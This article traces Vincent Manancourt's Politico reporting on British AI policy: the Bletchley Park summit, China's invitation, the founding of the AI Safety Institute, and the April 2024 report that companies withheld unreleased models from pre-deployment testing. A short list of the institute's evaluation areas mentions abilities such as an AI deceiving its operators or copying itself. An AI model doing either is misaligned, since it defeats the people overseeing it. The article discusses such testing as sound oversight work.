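# Vincent Manancourt's reporting on UK AI policy and the Bletchley Park summit

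## Manancourt's career and the British AI policy he covered

Vincent Manancourt is a journalist who led technology coverage in London for Politico, a political news organisation, from February 2023 until December 2024. He had previously covered European data protection law, first for a specialist publication and then for Politico in Brussels. In London, he reported on the first AI Safety Summit, which the British government held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, and on the government's founding of the AI Safety Institute (AISI), a state body that tests advanced AI models. He left Politico to join Milltown Partners, a policy and communications firm.

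### Data law, Brussels and Amazon

Manancourt holds Luxembourg and British nationality, grew up in Italy and Luxembourg, and studied mathematics at Edinburgh before a master's in international journalism at City University London, according to the Talking Biz News notice *Tech reporter Manancourt joins policy and comms firm* (Roush, 2024). After an internship at the Financial Times and some reporting for TechCityInsider, he spent about five years at the legal publisher Law Business Research, from September 2014 to November 2019 according to The Org's profile page, *Vincent Manancourt*. He wrote features there for Latin Lawyer and became the first deputy editor of Global Data Review, a publication on data law and policy.

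Manancourt joined Politico's technology team in Brussels in December 2019 to cover data protection (Ahmed, 2019, *Manancourt joins Politico tech team*). Much of the job concerned the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that took effect in 2018, and how national regulators were implementing it.

Manancourt's investigation of Amazon appeared on 24 February 2021, and the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre lists it as *Whistleblowers sound alarm over Amazon user data security; incl. co. comments* (Manancourt, 2021). It relied on accounts from three former senior information security employees, one in the EU and two in the United States. All three told Politico that they had repeatedly tried to warn Amazon's leadership in Seattle, and that the company had sidelined them, dismissed them or pushed them out, according to the opening reposted in *Millions of people's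 data is at risk* (Dissent, 2021). They alleged that Amazon had a poor grasp of what data it held, where it was stored and who could access it, according to a summary by the IAPP (2021), an association of privacy professionals. An Amazon spokesman called the claims "inaccurate, unsubstantiated and dated".

Five months later Luxembourg's data protection regulator, the CNPD, fined Amazon €746 million, then a record under the GDPR. Roush wrote in the 2024 notice that Manancourt's reporting "contributed" to the fine. The history of the case gives this claim little support, because the CNPD's inquiry was already about two years old when the Politico story came out. The inquiry opened in 2019 after a complaint lodged in France, according to Paperjam (2026), a Luxembourg business publication. The privacy group La Quadrature du Net filed the complaint in 2018, according to The Next Web's *EU slaps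 Amazon with record $887M fine over ad targeting practices* (2021).

Manancourt's sources had also talked about a different subject, weak security. La Quadrature du Net had complained that Amazon targeted advertisements at people without their free consent. The CNPD found that Amazon could not justify this by "legitimate interest", a ground on which the GDPR sometimes lets a company process personal data without asking. When the fine became public, Amazon said there had been no data breach, and the law firm McGuireWoods (2021) concluded "with a reasonable degree of certainty" that the penalty concerned advertising. Luxembourg's secrecy rules kept the decision out of public view while appeals ran, so outsiders could not check the regulator's reasons at the time.

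On appeal, Luxembourg's Administrative Court upheld the CNPD's findings on legitimate interest, transparency and people's rights to see, correct and object to the use of their data. None of the breaches that Paperjam lists is a security failing. The regulator's own account, CNPD (2026), gives no sign that the Politico story hardened attitudes inside the CNPD before it set the fine, though that remains possible. On 12 March 2026 the court annulled the fine because the CNPD had not examined whether Amazon broke the rules deliberately or negligently, a step that EU case law has required since December 2023. The regulator must now decide again whether to impose a penalty.

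### London and the light-touch white paper

Politico moved Manancourt to London as senior technology reporter to lead an expanded British operation, Roush (2023) reported on 6 February 2023 in *Manancourt to lead UK tech coverage for Politico*. OpenAI had released ChatGPT ten weeks earlier. Rishi Sunak, a Conservative with long-standing connections in Silicon Valley, had been prime minister since the previous autumn.

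In March 2023 Sunak's government published a white paper, a formal statement of policy, on AI regulation. It kept to British ministers' long-standing line that the state should regulate the uses of AI rather than the underlying technology, and that existing regulators should do so in their own fields. The white paper acknowledged that foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind products such as ChatGPT, might strain this arrangement. Ministers still judged it "premature to take specific regulatory action" against them, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a history of British AI regulation by Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025) for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation.

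Objections came quickly. At about the same time, the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning non-profit, published an open letter asking developers for a six-month pause in training systems larger than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. The Conservative MP Damian Collins cited the letter in the Commons and argued that companies should have to show their systems were safe. In the Lords, the Liberal Democrat Lord Clement-Jones predicted "toothless exhortation by sectoral regulators" and no regulation of AI development.

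Sunak responded over the following months by building expertise inside government and calling an international meeting, while holding off on legislation. In April 2023 he announced a £100 million Foundation Model Taskforce, modelled on the team that had bought Britain's COVID-19 vaccines. Its purpose was at first largely industrial. Ministers wanted Britain to develop "sovereign capabilities" in AI and adopt the technology widely, and safety was one of several aims. The emphasis shifted towards safety in June, when Sunak announced the summit and appointed Ian Hogarth to lead the taskforce. Hogarth was a technology entrepreneur who had signed the pause letter and had argued in the Financial Times for slowing the race to build artificial general intelligence. The government later renamed the team the Frontier AI Taskforce.

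### Frontier models and testing before release

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. GPT-4 was a frontier model in the spring of 2023 but is now far behind the frontier. Researchers who favoured regulating such models used the term more narrowly, for models that might have abilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety, for instance in cyberattacks or biology. The idea appealed partly because only a few companies could afford the computing power to build such a model, so rules for the frontier would leave most of the industry alone. Critics replied that the idea would concentrate power and draw attention to speculative dangers.

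Legislators need a more precise threshold than "most capable". The EU's AI Act set one at 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations, the elementary arithmetic steps used to train a model. Only a handful of models had passed that threshold when EU negotiators proposed it. The British government did not adopt a figure. In *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), AISI's founding paper, the government acknowledged that the term was contested and said it was using it to mean the cutting edge of the technology. It also allowed the institute to examine narrower systems with a high potential for harm.

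In pre-deployment testing, a developer gives an outside body access to a model before releasing it. The testers examine what the model can do and how well its safeguards hold, so that the developer can fix problems before the public can use the model. A recent case is Mythos, a family of models from the American company Anthropic. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), AISI was the only body outside the United States to get early access to Mythos, so that it could look for vulnerabilities before the models went into critical infrastructure.

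The Carnegie Endowment likens AISI's work to crash-testing a car or trialling a new drug. The comparison gives a fair idea of when the testing happens but overstates AISI's authority. A regulator can keep a drug off the market if its trials go badly. British officials wrote in 2023 that AISI's evaluations were not pass/fail tests, and that it would not certify any system as safe or take responsibility for release decisions. After AISI tested Mythos, the think tank CEPA also wrote that the institute cannot impose its decisions on companies.

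### Bletchley and the founding of AISI

A week before the summit, Sunak noted in a speech at the Royal Society that the only people testing frontier models were the people building them, and said the country should not rely on companies "marking their own homework". He also said that Britain would not "rush to regulate". He was offering outside scrutiny without a law to compel it, including through the institute he announced that day.

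The Bletchley summit brought ministers together with the heads of AI companies. It produced the Bletchley Declaration, a statement on the risks of frontier AI signed by 29 parties, including the United States, China and the European Union. Governments also commissioned a scientific report on those risks, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and agreed to meet again. TIME later reported that nine AI companies had agreed to give government institutes access to their models before release, a voluntary public commitment that no law enforces.

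AISI began at the summit, when the Frontier AI Taskforce was renamed and made permanent. It kept the taskforce's research team and its chair, Hogarth. The taskforce's other jobs, finding uses for AI in public services and strengthening British capabilities, stayed in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Ministers promised to maintain the taskforce's 2024–25 level of funding each year until the end of the decade, provided the institute could show it still needed the money. They said its mission was "to minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from advances in AI.

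Its first evaluations were to cover four areas:

- help that a model might give to criminals, hackers or people seeking weapons
- harm to society, such as bias, manipulation and damage to democracy
- the strength of a system's own safeguards
- abilities that could lead to a loss of human control, such as deceiving operators or copying itself

The case for having a state body do this testing was partly that nobody outside the companies could verify the companies' own results, and partly that some tests draw on secret national security knowledge that only governments hold.

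All of this depended on access to the leading companies' models, as the UK government acknowledged in the founding paper. The companies had promised the taskforce "priority access" earlier in 2023, but officials wrote only that they would "seek" the same for the new institute. According to a TIME feature excerpted by DiscountMags, Sunak obtained the earlier promise from company heads in person. Manancourt later covered whether the companies kept it, writing with colleagues in April 2024 that some were withholding unreleased models from AISI.

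In a 2024 feature, Manancourt also reported praise for the institute from Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. Clark said he would once have expected a government body testing models before release to go "extraordinarily wrong". Instead, he had found that AISI worked at the speed of a start-up and ran large-scale tests as soon as it had access. Ritchie and colleagues quote the remark as evidence of the institute's standing. The remark is useful evidence, but it comes from a company that AISI tests and covers only that company's experience.

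### The change of government

By February 2024 Sunak's ministers had come to expect that every country would eventually want mandatory rules for the most capable systems, but they said Britain's existing approach was enough for the moment. Sunak then called a general election for July 2024 and lost it to Keir Starmer's Labour Party, which had promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies" building the most powerful models.

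The new government was slow to act on that promise. In the King's Speech, which sets out a government's legislative programme, ministers promised to "establish the appropriate legislation" but did not commit to a bill in that session. Peter Kyle had attacked Sunak after Bletchley for refusing to hurry, but as technology secretary he spoke of showing "a bit of sense of humility" towards companies that outspend the British state on innovation. Ritchie and colleagues suggest that one possible reason for the delay was ministers' fear of losing overseas investment, especially from America. Manancourt covered the Labour government for about five months before he left Politico, and no bill on frontier AI had appeared by then.

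### What carries his name

Roush announced Manancourt's move to Milltown Partners on 12 December 2024, so Politico's reporting on later events is other people's work. Those events include the Paris AI summit in February 2025 and the renaming of AISI as the AI Security Institute, which happened on 14 February 2025 according to a note at the top of *Our First Year*, a retrospective by Ilott and Leung, two of the institute's leaders.

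The same caution applies to the months when he was in the job, because he led the newspaper's coverage but did not write all of it. For example, the Institute for Government, a think tank, cites Politico's story of 29 March 2023 on the white paper, which A. Dickson wrote. Manancourt's confirmed bylines include two pieces on British AI policy that Ritchie and colleagues list: a 2023 story, written with Emilio Casalicchio, on the government's refusal to drop China from the summit despite a spying scandal, and the 2024 feature with the Clark interview. The April 2024 report on withheld models was also a joint effort, so credit for it belongs to the whole team.

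Manancourt's own opinions on AI policy don't appear in any of this material. The headline of the 2024 feature, "Inside Britain's plan to save the world from runaway AI", could be admiring or ironic, and editors often write headlines. Roush gave no reason for Manancourt's move to Milltown Partners, and a job he began in December 2024 isn't evidence of what he thought while reporting on Bletchley.

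## Reports from officials and insiders on the summit and who shaped it

In August 2023, less than three months before the summit, the British government had not settled who would come. *UK "Global AI Summit" Update* (2023), a briefing by the law firm Akin Gump dated 10 August, listed open questions including who in government was running the event, what it should produce, and whether civil society and China would have a place. Two weeks later, Manancourt and two colleagues published a story on China.

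### The invitation to China

Manancourt, Tom Bristow and Laurie Clarke published "China expected at UK AI summit despite pushback from allies" on 25 August, according to an archived Politico author page. A short, unsigned Sumability summary under the same title identifies the objecting allies as Japan, the United States and the European Union. It describes British officials as wanting a broad summit but needing to involve Beijing without upsetting those partners, possibly by including China in policy discussions while keeping it away from the centre of the diplomatic events.

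The list of objecting governments comes from a second-hand summary, which is weak evidence. CADE's *UK defends decision to invite China to upcoming AI safety summit* lends it some support, mentioning debate over the invitation among Britain's G7 allies. It is harder to establish why those allies objected. Japan chaired the G7 that year, and the group was drawing up its own principles for AI developers without China, which may explain some of Japan's reluctance.

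Conservative opponents of the invitation to China gave their reasons publicly. Liz Truss, Sunak's predecessor as prime minister, wrote to ask him to reconsider. She wanted Britain to work with allies rather than "those seeking to subvert freedom and democracy", according to Chatham House's *Balancing China's role in the UK's AI agenda* (2023). Sunak answered that any serious AI strategy had to at least try to engage the leading AI powers.

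Some AI governance researchers had made a more specific case for inviting China. GovAI's *What Should the Global Summit on AI Safety Try to Accomplish?* reports that several participants in a discussion before the summit thought the event might be a unique chance to include Beijing. They expected other governments to keep China out of venues such as the G7 and the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. They also thought Chinese AI policy might be open to outside influence only for a short time.

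In September a row over alleged Chinese spying at Westminster gave opponents of inviting China a new argument. Manancourt and Emilio Casalicchio reported that the government would keep China on the list anyway. Ritchie and colleagues, citing their story, write that Sunak's team felt any summit agreement would mean far less without China's support. James Cleverly, the foreign secretary, confirmed the invitation on 19 September (Hughes, 2023, *China invited to Sunak's AI summit despite Westminster spy row*), 25 days after the Politico story. Even in the last week of October, the deputy prime minister, Oliver Dowden, would say only that China had accepted and that ministers would "wait to see everyone who actually turns up", according to LBC's *China has accepted UK invite to AI summit, says Dowden*.

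China attended the summit. Henshall (2023), in *Why China's Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant*, describes its vice-minister of science and technology, Wu Zhaohui, sharing the opening stage with Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (2026) lists the 28 participants that Britain invited to the ministerial meeting on the first day and that signed the Bletchley Declaration. Britain also signed, making 29 signatories. The list includes China, along with Japan, the United States and the EU, the three that had reportedly objected in August. None of the three stayed away or withheld a signature because of China.

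The second day bears on the other part of the August story, about a limited role for China. China was absent from the official handshakes and the group photograph, and Britain did not list it among the "like-minded" participants. British officials declined to say why. China's science ministry then announced that Wu had attended a ministerial meeting that day, which nobody had previously reported, according to Reuters' *China Took Part in Leaders' AI Meeting* (2023).

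Matt Clifford, who had represented Sunak in preparing the summit, cleared up the confusion a week later in the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023). He described two parallel meetings on the Thursday. Sunak chaired one for like-minded countries, on security co-operation and model testing. The technology secretary chaired the other, which commissioned the scientific report on AI risks. Ministers from all the participating countries could join the second meeting, and China attended.

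Manancourt and his colleagues were therefore right that China would come. They also came close in predicting a limited role for it, though China did more than "policy discussions" might suggest, since Beijing signed the declaration and backed the scientific report.

It is less clear whether allied pressure produced this arrangement. Clifford told MPs there had been no disagreement and no change of plan. He said there was little point in negotiating tests with Beijing because Chinese AI companies did not serve Western customers, nor Western companies Chinese ones. He also mentioned "aligned values" and long-standing security ties, which resembles Truss's argument. He said the organisers had decided "early on", but he also told the committee he had joined the department ten weeks before the hearing, around the end of August and after the Politico story. Even an early decision by his team could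 therefore have been a response to the allies' complaints, though officials could also have planned it that way before anybody complained.

### The wider contest over AI rules

In March 2024, the month the EU passed its AI Act, Manancourt shared a byline with Mark Scott, Gian Volpicelli, Mohar Chatterjee and others on a Politico investigation into the international contest over AI rules. By then Britain's main competitors in setting rules had chosen measures with more force than a summit declaration. President Biden had timed an executive order to coincide with Bletchley that required American developers of systems more advanced than any then in existence to report their training runs and safety tests to the government. The EU's law placed duties on companies selling into its market. Sunak's declaration, as Clifford told MPs, was not a treaty and created no formal obligations.

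Britain contributed its ability to bring governments together, which depended on their continued cooperation. The Institute for Government, in *Rishi Sunak's AI summit gamble paid off*, judged that other governments had "humoured as much as embraced" British hopes of leadership and doubted that they would do so again. China's later conduct partly supports that doubt. It did not sign the declaration from the next summit, which Britain co-chaired in Seoul in May 2024, although a Chinese start-up, Zhipu AI, joined the companies making safety commitments there. China signed again in Paris in 2025.

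### Matt Clifford's part

Clifford ran Entrepreneur First, an investment firm that helps people start technology companies, and chaired ARIA, a government research funding agency. On 10 August 2023, Sunak appointed him and Jonathan Black, a civil servant on leave at Oxford, as his representatives for the summit. TIME credits Clifford with leading the negotiations at Bletchley. He left two days after appearing before the committee. When an MP asked why he wasn't joining AISI, he replied that he had "patient, but not infinitely patient, shareholders".

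His testimony is the most detailed public account of the summit by one of its organisers, but it is also an assessment of his own work by someone with money in the technology sector. He called the testing agreement a "landmark", for example, though he conceded under questioning that the companies could in theory walk away from it the next day.

Clifford attributed the urgency to the amount of money going into new models. OpenAI had reportedly spent about $60 million training GPT-4, and he expected developers to release models in 2024 costing 10 to 100 times as much. More spending had so far produced more capable systems, but nobody could predict which abilities would appear. He thought the danger from existing models was "relatively low". The summit was about the models that might come next and who would be able to use them.

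He also argued that commercial pressure had increased since GPT-4. OpenAI had spent six months testing that model before release, when it had no serious competitor. With rivals in the market, a company would lose customers with each further month of testing.

### Clarke's article and the argument about influence

On 14 September 2023 Politico published "How Silicon Valley doomers are shaping Rishi Sunak's AI plans". "Doomer" is an unflattering word for someone who thinks AI may well cause a catastrophe. The article argued, as its headline suggests, that people in the technology industry who held this view were influencing the prime minister's policy. Laurie Clarke wrote it alone, though Clarke and Manancourt had shared the byline on the China story three weeks earlier.

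Ritchie and colleagues cite Manancourt's 2024 feature on Britain's AI plans for an account of what the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic told Sunak in May 2023. The three men discussed how severe the risk to human existence might be, and argued that Britain could lead an international summit on governing AI. Manancourt was reporting what the executives asked for, which doesn't commit him to Clarke's thesis.

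Critics of the summit made several complaints. IRIS's *Bletchley Park AI Summit* (2023), a commentary from a French institute for international affairs, objected that the organisers had focused on the most extreme risks and neglected the more general problem of making models reliable. Its subtitle referred to "smart lobbying". Another complaint was that treating the largest models as uniquely dangerous could give the largest companies more power, because governments might write rules that only those companies can afford to follow, or restrict the open release of models that smaller firms depend on.

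The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee took up the second complaint in a February 2024 report on large language models. It warned of regulatory capture, in which the companies a government means to control come to steer its policy. The committee was describing a danger for ministers to guard against, not finding that capture had already taken place.

Officials rejected the idea that they had ignored present harms. Emran Mian, the senior civil servant who gave evidence beside Clifford, said press reports had "massively oversold" the division between people worried about current harms and those worried about extinction. He pointed to the published list of civil society groups at the summit, which he said fit neither camp.

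Clifford gave the example of a roundtable that opened with a demonstration of bias by AISI researchers. They showed that a model gave less ambitious advice when the user's questions hinted at a working-class background. This disproves the claim that the organisers left bias out altogether, but not the complaint about priorities, because Clifford also acknowledged that the summit had focused "in particular on catastrophic risk". He told MPs that governments still disagreed about whether bias and unequal economic effects counted as safety issues.

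He was similarly open about market power. Delegates had often raised it, he said, because only a few companies could afford to train the largest models, and all of them were in the United States, London or China. Some wanted developers to publish their models in full, so that people could examine and adapt them without relying on a few American firms. Others replied that nobody could withdraw a dangerous model after its release. That second argument could be right even though large companies with closed models stand to gain if it prevails.

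The defenders' strongest point is that concern about catastrophic risk extended well beyond the people with access to Downing Street. Hundreds of scientists and executives had signed a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI before Sunak announced the summit, according to ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.'s AI Summit* (2023). The signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, as well as Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI who had just resigned from Google to speak freely about the risks. Hinton's signature is better evidence than the company heads' that the worry was more than a sales pitch or a bid for favourable rules, though it cannot settle whether a summit should have put that worry first.

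### Access and decisions

There is solid evidence that the companies had access to the government. Perrigo (2025), in *Ground zero for AI safety*, describes how the heads of the three companies, Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, met Sunak and his officials in the cabinet room at 10 Downing Street in May 2023. Few people campaigning about AI's present harms could have expected such a meeting.

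The summit is the best candidate for evidence that access changed a decision. The executives suggested one in May, and Sunak announced one in June. Manancourt's account of the May meeting is therefore more useful than a list of advisers and their connections, since it ties particular people to a particular request that the government then granted. But a Lords committee had already proposed a global AI summit in London in 2018, though on ethics. Sunak was also looking for an international role for Britain, so the executives may have suggested something he already wanted. Ritchie and colleagues report the sequence without saying that the meeting caused the decision.

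The case that the companies influenced policy is weaker for the government's refusal to legislate, although the refusal suited them. Ministers had already called action on foundation models premature in the March white paper, two months before the executives came to Downing Street. The May meeting therefore can't have created that policy, though lobbying may have helped keep it in place.

Ian Hogarth's appointment to lead the taskforce is a different kind of evidence, because Sunak gave a known critic of the AI race a job and a say in public spending. But Sunak may have picked Hogarth because he had already decided to turn the taskforce towards safety, and Britain never adopted the pause in training that Hogarth wanted.

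Hassabis and Clifford both kept their access when the government's main interest in AI moved from catastrophe to growth. Hassabis, who had briefed Sunak on whether AI threatened human existence, was the guest speaker in November 2024 when Keir Starmer's cabinet agreed its commitment to AI, according to the New Statesman (2026). Clifford later wrote Labour's plan for AI, which called for more investment in computing infrastructure and wider use of the technology. Their continued access fits the critics' worry about the industry's influence better than it fits the claim that "doomers" had captured British policy.

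## The April 2024 report that AI companies were withholding unreleased models

In April 2024, almost six months after the Bletchley summit, Politico reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not let the AI Safety Institute, which the prime minister had founded, test their newest models before release. It reported that Google DeepMind had given the institute some access. Organisations that discussed the story credited Politico without naming reporters, so Manancourt's share of the joint work is unconfirmed.

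### Claims, reasons and sources

The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, summarised the story in its newsletter, writing that the three companies had "all failed to share their models" with AISI before deployment. Politico's claims were a little narrower. Its claim about Anthropic concerned Claude 3, which the company had released in March. OpenAI and Meta had not yet given AISI access to models they were about to release, so both could still have done so before deployment.

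Politico relied on four unnamed sources, whom it described as close to the matter, for its account of OpenAI and Meta. Readers could not tell whether they worked for AISI, the companies or someone else, or judge what each was in a position to know. Two executives spoke on the record. Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs and a former British deputy prime minister, complained about companies having to meet burdensome requirements in every jurisdiction. He said Meta's "principal relationship" was with the American AI safety institute. Jack Clark of Anthropic called pre-deployment testing "a nice idea but very difficult to implement", and said his company was working with AISI on how to do it.

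Neither Clegg nor Clark denied that his company had withheld models. Clegg objected to Britain testing models from Meta, an American company, while Clark cited a practical difficulty. Unnamed people at the companies also worried about trade secrets leaking and tests delaying a release.

Concern about delays predated the April report. In February, three months after the summit, the Financial Times reported that companies still wanted to know how long AISI's tests would take and what would happen if the institute found a flaw, according to Digital Watch's *Major tech companies urging UK to expedite AI safety tests*. They were also pressing the institute to work faster, and people close to the companies pointed out that no law obliged them to change or postpone a product because of a test, according to China Daily.

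The worry about trade secrets depends on what testers could see. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* (2024), a critique of AISI by a British research organisation, says testers usually get access through an application programming interface (API). They send the model prompts and read its answers, but can't inspect its training data. This access reveals much less than a copy of the model would, but it would still tell officials that an unannounced model existed and roughly what it could do, which a competitor would like to know.

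### The wording of the testing statement

Ministers traced the companies' promise to the second day of the Bletchley summit. *Safety Testing* (2023), the statement the UK government issued as chair of that session, lists the leaders of ten countries and the European Union alongside ten companies, including all four in Politico's story.

The participants acknowledged that it was critical to assess the risks of new models "before and after they are deployed". This is the closest the document comes to promising pre-deployment testing, and it doesn't specify who should assess the risks. Developers accepted responsibility for devising and running their own safety tests. Governments recognised an increasing role in "seeing that external evaluations are undertaken" for frontier models "developed within their countries", in line with local law.

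On an ordinary reading, those last four quoted words meant that the US government would ensure that outsiders tested the models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, which are American companies. The British government would do the same for Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London. Governments also planned to share results, where they safely could, with other countries in which a model would be deployed. Britain might therefore receive findings about an American model without ever receiving the model.

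Other passages point towards a larger British role. One preserves governments' responsibilities wherever a model is deployed, so Britain kept a legitimate interest in American products that its citizens would use. Another requires AISI to have its tests ready for the next generation of models, including those due for release in 2024. Since most frontier developers were American, AISI can hardly have been planning to test only British models. But the statement doesn't oblige any company to give Britain a model, set a deadline for doing so, or describe what access would involve.

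Meta's position therefore seems less evasive when read alongside the text than it did in the newsletter. The Center for AI Safety had objected that the United States had agreed to collaborate with Britain on testing. That is a fair point, but two governments can collaborate by sharing methods and results, as envisaged in the testing statement, without each testing every model.

The division of labour in the statement also matches Politico's report that the London company gave access and three American ones did not. A simpler possible explanation for that difference is that the British government had more influence over a company based in its own capital.

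### How ministers described the agreement

Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, went further than the testing statement. He announced a "landmark agreement" under which like-minded governments and AI companies would work together to test new models before release. He said the partnership rested on "a series of principles", but he also welcomed the companies' agreement "to deepen the privileged access that the UK has to their models". The statement contains no such agreement. Either the companies had agreed to something that the government left out of the statement, or Sunak was describing their goodwill as an agreement.

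The UK government's press release, *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing*, called the result both a "plan" and a "historic agreement". In it, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he was excited to see AISI launch and Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he looked forward to "partnering closely" with it, but neither committed to handing over a model.

Journalists and lawyers described the agreement differently. UKTN's *Companies agree to test safety of AI models before release, says Sunak* (2023) said it was unclear whether the agreement was binding, while Bracknell News' *AI Safety Institute will make UK global hub, Rishi Sunak says* described it as voluntary for the time being. The Otago Daily Times' *AI developers and govts agree on testing* reported a narrower deal, on the "principle" that models should be rigorously assessed. *AI safety risk testing regime agreed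 at safety summit*, from the law firm Pinsent Masons, said the companies had accepted a system of tests by government agencies.

Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, told the Commons a week later that Britain had secured "an agreement on Government-led testing pre-deployment of the models", according to Hansard's record of the debate, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Summit* (2023). Her claim went further than Sunak's, because he had spoken of governments and companies working together and she put governments in charge. Greg Clark, the Conservative who chaired the science committee, then welcomed the "access to the frontier models that the summit agreed", although the published statement had not promised any access.

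Matt Rodda, replying for Labour, pointed out that every commitment was voluntary and asked what would happen if a company decided to stop co-operating. Donelan called the agreement "monumental" and the start of a process, but did not describe any way to hold a company to it.

Donelan relied on the agreement more heavily on 13 December, before the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee. Asked why there was no AI bill, she cited the "landmark agreement around pre-deployment testing" as one of the things ministers had done instead. She said new models would arrive within six months, while passing a law took about a year. This was a reasonable argument for using the agreement as a stopgap, provided it worked. Matt Clifford had already conceded to the same committee that the companies could in theory walk away. Claude 3 came out less than three months after Donelan spoke,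 and if Politico was right, the agreement had not given AISI early access to it.

### What the companies had promised

Little evidence suggests that companies committed in writing to give AISI unreleased models. China Daily's account of the Financial Times story says companies signed voluntary commitments at the summit, but the testing statement is an unsigned chair's summary that contains no commitment to share unreleased models. A separate signed document could exist, but then it is odd that ministers never produced it when MPs asked how firm the arrangement was.

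The evidence for an informal understanding is better, and much of it predates Bletchley. Perrigo reports that Altman, Hassabis and Amodei each agreed to pre-release access when Sunak met them in May 2023. The three companies agreed in June to let officials examine their models for research and safety, according to Information Age's *UK government calls for AI infrastructure access ahead of global summit*. Officials were still negotiating the details as the summit approached. That history is consistent with Sunak's word "deepen", since an arrangement already existed in some form. It also fits the word "seek" in AISI's founding paper.

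The Ada Lovelace Institute also says the commitment came before the summit. It lists Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic as the companies that promised AISI early access, though AISI did not yet have that name.

Some readers of the Center for AI Safety's newsletter doubted that the companies had made any commitment. One commenter suspected that Politico had invented it or that the facts had changed in the retelling, and thought the supposed agreement was probably just the Bletchley testing session. Another replied that the companies had very likely agreed to something verbally, because their executives had not disputed it when reporters asked. In this commenter's view, the companies had broken the spirit of an agreement but no specific written promise. The newsletter's editors then rewrote their opening paragraph to explain the evidence for the commitment more clearly.

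The sceptical commenter was right about the document. The suggestion that Politico made up the commitment is much harder to accept, because Sunak, Donelan and AISI's chair had all publicly described an agreement before the story appeared. If there was a misunderstanding, it came from the government.

The companies' failure to deny making a promise is weaker evidence that they made one than it may seem. A participant in another online discussion suggested that they might have kept quiet to avoid embarrassing the prime minister, and that a denial would have been awkward while they were still negotiating with AISI. But Clark's answer is more informative than silence, because he had an obvious opportunity to say that Anthropic had never agreed to pre-deployment testing and instead talked about how hard such testing was.

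OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind most likely had an informal understanding with Britain. There is less evidence that Meta made a promise. It was not one of the three companies at the May meeting or in the June agreement, and it is missing from the Ada Lovelace Institute's list. Only its name on the testing statement and Sunak's general remark about the companies at Bletchley suggest that it promised anything. Meta, which was the most blunt about preferring an American tester, may therefore also have promised Britain the least.

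Even where an understanding existed, its terms were loose enough that both sides could feel wronged. An AISI official who remembered the Downing Street meeting could see the launch of Claude 3 without a British test as a breach, while someone at Anthropic could answer that the company had agreed to work towards testing and was doing so.

### Who had given AISI access

On 5 February, more than two months before Politico's story, Hogarth (2024) announced in *AI Safety Institute*, his third progress report as chair, that AISI had "started pre-deployment testing on models from leading AI companies". He wrote that companies had agreed at Bletchley to let governments test their models before release, and that the institute was "putting that into practice". He did not name the models or the companies.

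The plurals "models" and "companies" seem to contradict the claim that only Google DeepMind had shared anything, but Politico's specific accusations could still be true. They concerned three companies, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, while nine had agreed to testing by Hogarth's count. AISI could have been testing models from Google DeepMind and, say, Microsoft or Inflection while the three accused companies gave it nothing.

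The institute later described its testing more modestly. In May 2024 AISI said that year's Budget had announced its testing of "a frontier model before it was deployed", in the singular. It also reported "real engagement" from leading companies on pre-deployment testing, which could mean anything from full access to a series of meetings. Perhaps AISI had begun work on several models by February and finished only one before its release. Digital Watch's summary of the Financial Times story gives Google's Gemini Ultra as an example of a model the institute was testing, which fits Politico's account of DeepMind.

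The most direct challenge to Politico's story came from a participant in the online discussion about the companies' silence. This person had heard privately, from people at AISI and at either OpenAI or Anthropic, that the story was "very wrong" and that DeepMind was not the only company sharing models before deployment. They had learned nothing more about what the companies had promised, and said it was hard to add more because information about unreleased models was secret.

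People inside AISI would have known the truth, so the objection deserves some weight. But it is hearsay from unidentified people, without a specific model or date. Staff at AISI and the companies also had an interest in playing down a story that embarrassed both. Politico's four sources were anonymous too, but its reporters knew who they were and had put the claims to company executives, who responded without denying them.

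The two accounts may also conflict less than they seem to, because a company could have begun sharing a model after Politico's sources last checked, or people may have meant different things by "access". The Ada Lovelace Institute warned that a developer could let AISI test one version of a model and then release another with different safety features. Officials could then disagree about whether testing the first version counted as pre-deployment access.

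Outsiders had no good way to check whether the report was right. To prove it was sharing an unreleased model, a company would have had to reveal that the model existed. AISI could not name the model without breaking a confidence, and it needed companies to keep trusting it with such information. The institute declined to say publicly which companies' models it had tested, according to Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch*. The testing statement also did not ask anyone to tell Parliament or the public when a company refused. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a paper on why AI is hard to oversee, uses the term "proprietary opacity" for cases where outsiders could understand the information but its holder keeps it back for commercial reasons. Its clearest example is sentencing software protected as a trade secret, but the description also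 fits unreleased models. It proposes remedies including compulsory disclosure, which a voluntary scheme could not provide.

The same secrecy limits how far later accounts can corroborate the story. The Ada Lovelace Institute wrote in May 2024 that three of four major developers had failed to provide the access AISI had requested, but it attributed this figure to "recent reporting", so its article cannot count as a second source. A Commons committee also took up the story.

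The claim about Claude 3 was the easiest for the companies to correct, because Anthropic had already released the model and Clark could have told Politico that AISI had tested it. He instead described talks about how testing might work, which makes the Anthropic claim the best supported of the three. However, in September 2026 the Financial Times called Mythos 5.1 the first major model that a company had kept from the institute before launch, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. That can't be literally true if Anthropic released Claude 3 without a British test, though the newspaper may have been counting only from when such tests became routine.

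## What Parliament and the testing record later showed

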